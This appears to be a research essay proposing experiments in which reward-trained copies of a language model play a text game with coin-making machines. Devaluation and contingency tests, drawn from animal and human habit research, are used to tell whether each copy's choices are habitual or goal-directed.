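In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid to fetch a key and open a door. They estimated its beliefs about its situation from its internal activity and inferred how much it valued each situation from its moves. The belief-action gap is how much less value a move has than the best move under those beliefs. It averaged 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

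A habit could produce such a move, but so could other failures, and Okcu and colleagues say their measures do not identify the cause. The inferred values are also weak evidence of a goal. In new situations, they predicted 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning, compared with 25% for a random guess among four directions.

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) contains the nearest thing to a devaluation test. One prompt describes a building where room 1 leads to a chest with 10 dollars and room 2 to a chest with 50. The prompt then places the model halfway along the first route and has it find 100 dollars in that route's chest. Back in the lobby, the model has to combine this new value with the earlier description of the route. Across the paper's planning tasks, the eight models tested often invented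 impossible routes or went round in loops.

Those models are now old. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) report in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* that models with more than about ten billion parameters can infer unstated relationships. But a better score on the chest problem would still not be evidence about habits, because the model learns about the chests from the prompt alone and so has no history of rewarded choices from which a habit could form.

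Batteries of psychology experiments have the same limitation. *CogBench* (2024) ran seven experiments on over 35 language models without any fine-tuning. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) also tested models as released, and included a two-step task that people solve partly by planning. The models' average rewards ranged from 0.49 to 0.55, compared with 0.50 for random choice and 0.52 for the reference baseline, so the rewards give little evidence of whether a model planned. No published study appears to have trained a language model with rewards and then devalued an outcome.

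### Copies of one model with different rewards

An experiment with people offers a template for testing a model. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) had 90 people play one game for gold coins and another for silver coins, at a cost of one cent per choice. After 200 trials, the researchers told the players that the container for one kind of coin was full, so any more coins of that kind would be worthless. The players then made 20 choices without seeing the results. Those who cut back more on playing for the worthless coins had relied more on planning in the earlier trials.

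The following version for language models is only a proposal. In each round of a text game, the model comes to a machine and can run it or leave it. The amber machine makes gold coins, the violet machine makes silver coins, and the grey machine makes nothing. Running a machine takes four commands, which the prompt lists. After each correct command, the amber machine prints a green stamp and the violet machine prints a blue one. Each run has a small charge, which gives the model a reason to leave a machine whose products are worthless. The prompt doesn't mention a goal, because if it did, the test would measure how well the model follows a stated goal.

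The experimenter starts with one model, the base model, and trains several copies of it. The copies get the same prompts, stamps, coins and number of updates, but earn reward for different things. The table shows the credit for each command in a successful run, before subtracting the charge and any baseline.

| Copy | Reward | Command 1 | Command 2 | Command 3 | Command 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
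| Coin | 1 for the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stamps, long horizon | 0.25 for each stamp | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Stamps, short horizon | 0.25 for each stamp | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two stamp copies differ only in their credit horizon. The coin copy and the long-horizon stamp copy have the same horizon but differ in both the unit rewarded and what the reward depends on. To separate these two differences, the experiment needs one more copy, which earns a progress reward for each command. Its reward arrives step by step but depends only on the coin.

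Training can't favour coins over stamps if the two always arrive together. Byrnes raised this difficulty about models that want approval and models that want the project to succeed. The game should therefore announce in some rounds that a machine is out of metal and will give only stamps, and in others that it is out of ink and will give only a coin. The coin copy can then learn to leave machines without metal, and the stamp copies can learn to leave machines without ink.

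Giving each copy equal information is harder than giving it equal updates. A policy-gradient update changes the probability of the model's own commands, not of the game's replies, so a copy may never learn which machine makes which coin. What a model knows can also depend on its experience. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) found that small models trained on random walks through a grid developed a map of it, while models trained on efficient routes kept relying on the directions they had followed. Before the test, every copy and the base model should therefore read the same short record of earlier rounds, which shows what each machine produces.

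The experimenter also needs to train several copies of the model independently under each reward scheme. Testing one copy on thousands of choices measures that copy's behavior precisely, but it doesn't show whether another training run would produce the same behavior.

### Counting choices after devaluation

Once training ends, the game displays a message that the container for gold coins is full and that any more will be discarded. This message must never appear during training, or the copies would learn to stop when they see it. Each copy then gets 100 rounds at the amber machine and 100 at the violet one, and the game no longer prints stamps or coins. For half of the copies, silver loses its value instead of gold, in case models prefer gold.

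A simple index compares how often the copy runs each machine:

devaluation index = (valued − devalued) / (valued + devalued)

Here "valued" is the number of runs for the coin that still counts, and "devalued" is the number for the worthless one. An index of 1 means the copy runs only the useful machine, and 0 means devaluation makes no difference. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Model | Runs for valued coin | Runs for devalued coin | Index | Change from base model |
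|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80 | 20 | 0.6 | |
| Copy A | 90 | 10 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Copy B | 90 | 70 | 0.125 | −0.475 |

Compared with the base model, Copy A has become more sensitive to the coin's value, and Copy B has lost most of its sensitivity. Pretraining on human text may already have taught the base model to avoid pointless work, so without this comparison the experimenter might credit the reward scheme with all of Copy A's index of 0.8. If the base model had made 55 and 45 runs, its index would be 0.1, and Copy B's low score would not be a loss.

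The index can mislead when a copy rarely runs either machine. If it runs one machine three times and the other once, the index is 0.5, although the difference is only two runs. Gillan and colleagues used the difference between the two counts instead. A report of the experiment should give the counts as well as the index.

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes an experiment in which Han and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-4B to move through a text-based maze whose tiles carried rewards or penalties. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) repeated this training and tested the model on matched mazes before and after it. One test removed internal directions associated with good and bad outcomes, and measured how much this shrank the difference between the model's announced moves for good outcomes and for bad ones. The difference shrank by 1.8% before training, which could be chance,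 and by 19.3% afterwards. Reward training can therefore change how a model's internal representation of outcomes affects its actions. To turn the maze into a devaluation test, an experimenter would need to include two kinds of rewarding tile and make one of them worthless after training.

### Devaluing coins and stamps separately

A copy trained on stamps may have no goal involving coins. Suppose it runs the violet machine 90 times and the amber machine 88 times after gold coins have lost their value. Its index is 0.01, and an experimenter who ran no further tests would probably call its behaviour a habit.

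The experimenter should instead repeat the test with an untouched duplicate of the same trained copy, which is impossible with a rat. This time the game displays a message that the card for green stamps is full and the amber machine still makes gold coins. If the copy now runs the violet machine 90 times and the amber machine 10 times, its index is 0.8. In that case the copy is goal-directed, but its goal is approval of its steps, which is why it ignored the loss of the coins in the earlier test.

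| Runs after coins lose value | Runs after stamps lose value | Most likely reading | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Stay the same | Goal-directed towards the final outcome | The copy misunderstood the stamp announcement |
| Stay the same | Fall | Goal-directed towards step approval | The copy took the loss of stamps as a sign that the machine no longer worked |
| Fall | Fall | Goal-directed towards both | The copy stops after any announcement that something is worthless |
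| Stay the same | Stay the same | Possibly a habit | The copy pursues something else, or neither announcement worked |

Every copy needs both tests, because the reward scheme doesn't determine what a copy pursues. A copy trained on coins might have learned to pursue stamps, which usually come before coins.

### Other reasons for ignoring a devaluation

Psychologists often devalue money or points by telling people that they no longer count, which de Wit and colleagues call instructed devaluation. With a language model, this method also tests how well the model follows instructions, which reward training may have changed. A control announcement unrelated to value, such as a request to write all commands in capitals, would show whether one copy of the model responds more to announcements in general than another.

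The experimenter could also devalue the gold coin through experience, by giving the model some gold and silver coins, with no machine present, and sending it to a shop that refuses gold. This is closer to how researchers make rats averse to a food. The shop visits take place within the prompt, so the model needs no further training.

Either method can fail. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, re-examined experiments in which many people kept working for a food after eating their fill of it. They ran a similar experiment with 107 people but used money instead of food, so that responding for the devalued outcome caused a loss. Most participants responded in a goal-directed way, whether they had trained for one day or three. People were more likely to persist if devaluation had been less effective for them, and these included people who had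 misunderstood the instructions. In the older data, persistence was also more common where devaluation had been less effective.

An average across participants can hide such failures, so each trained copy needs its own check. Gillan and colleagues gave players four seconds to collect coins freely from a display containing both kinds. A model could make a similar choice between free gold and silver coins. If it still takes gold as readily as silver, the announcement has not worked.

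Measuring the model's internal activity could supplement this check. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a signal inside Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. Preference training could raise this signal for a rewarded behaviour, such as using a certain word. If the signal stayed high at the amber machine after gold had lost its value, the copy's assessment of running the machine had probably not changed. Habit or a misunderstood announcement could explain this, so the signal would not replace the other checks.

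A model may also understand that gold is worthless and still not apply this at the machine. In *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) simulated an agent that always plans and has no habit system. The agent learned to press a lever for food and later became ill after eating the food. It then pressed less than a control agent if it had become ill in the same setting as the lever, but just as much as the control if it had become ill in a different setting, because it had inferred that different rules applied in that setting.

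The same agent could still pass a consumption test, because that test, like the illness sessions, involved no lever. A free choice between coins would therefore not rule out this explanation for a language model. The game should announce the devaluation in the same format as its other messages. The experimenter should then ask an untouched copy of the model whether gold coins from the amber machine still count, because asking the model being tested could remind it to stop.

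Momennejad and colleagues cite tests of three artificial agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. All three failed to adapt when the rewards in part of the environment changed.

Persistence alone does not prove a habit, so the experimenter also needs positive evidence. *Stimulus control of habits* describes a way to look for it. The rats that kept pressing for sucrose pellets they had come to dislike had two levers that earned the same pellets. A steady light with noise signalled that one lever would work, and a flashing light with clicks signalled that the other would. In the unrewarded test, the rats mostly pressed the lever that matched the current signal, as they should if the signal triggered a habit.

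In a further experiment, one signal came to predict reward only half the time. Pressing in response to that signal became sensitive to devaluation, while pressing in response to the reliable signal did not. A version for language models could give each machine its own opening message and make one message less reliable late in training. If a copy ran the machines out of habit, then after devaluation it should keep responding to the reliable message but respond less to the unreliable one.

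The design with two coins may itself prevent habits, as two levers with different foods did for Kosaki and Dickinson's rats, and *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reports that many studies have found no habits after extensive training. However, Bar Or and Klavir (2021), in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, trained mice on two levers with two different rewards, and the action that the mice had practised extensively no longer responded to devaluation. If none of the language-model copies showed a habit, the experimenter should repeat the training with two machines that make the same coin. There would then be no valued coin for comparison, so the experimenter would need control copies that are not told about the devaluation.

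Time to think could also hide a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people responded out of habit when they had to act quickly but were goal-directed when they had more time. A language model is in a similar position when it has to choose before writing any reasoning, as in the experiment by Okcu and colleagues. Each copy should take the test both with and without reasoning. If devaluation affects a copy's choices only after it has reasoned, the copy can override its first response but may still have a habit.

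### Making the action unnecessary

Devaluation does not show whether a copy responds when its actions stop making a difference. To test this, the experimenter takes fresh duplicates of the trained copies and continues their reward training under a new rule. Suppose the amber machine originally produces a gold coin in 90% of runs, and the coin never appears without a run. Under the new rule, the coin also appears in 90% of the rounds when the copy does not run the machine. The coin's contingency on running the machine falls from 0.9 to 0, while the violet machine works as before. For copies trained on stamps, green stamps arrive in the same way without any commands.

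Because each run carries a small charge, a copy now earns more by leaving the amber machine alone. Reward training should therefore eventually teach even a habitual copy to stop running it, so behavior at the end of training doesn't distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. The early rounds are more informative. If each training attempt contains 20 rounds, the copy can read that coins keep arriving whether or not it runs the machine. A goal-directed copy could stop within the first attempt, before any update, while a habitual one would keep running the machine until training weakened the habit.

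A copy that always runs the machine would never discover the free coins. The experimenter should therefore lock the amber machine in a few rounds, so that every copy sees coins arrive without a run. A copy's behaviour could also change quickly across updates because the copy learns well, whether or not the behaviour was habitual. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* found that models whose earlier rewards had depended on their actions learned more from later training.

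The two tests may give different results for the same copy, as they can for animals. According to *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making*, the insular cortex, a brain region, would seem necessary for goal-directed action under one test and irrelevant under the other. Similarly, a language model might stop running the amber machine when coins arrive anyway, but keep running it when the coins are worthless.
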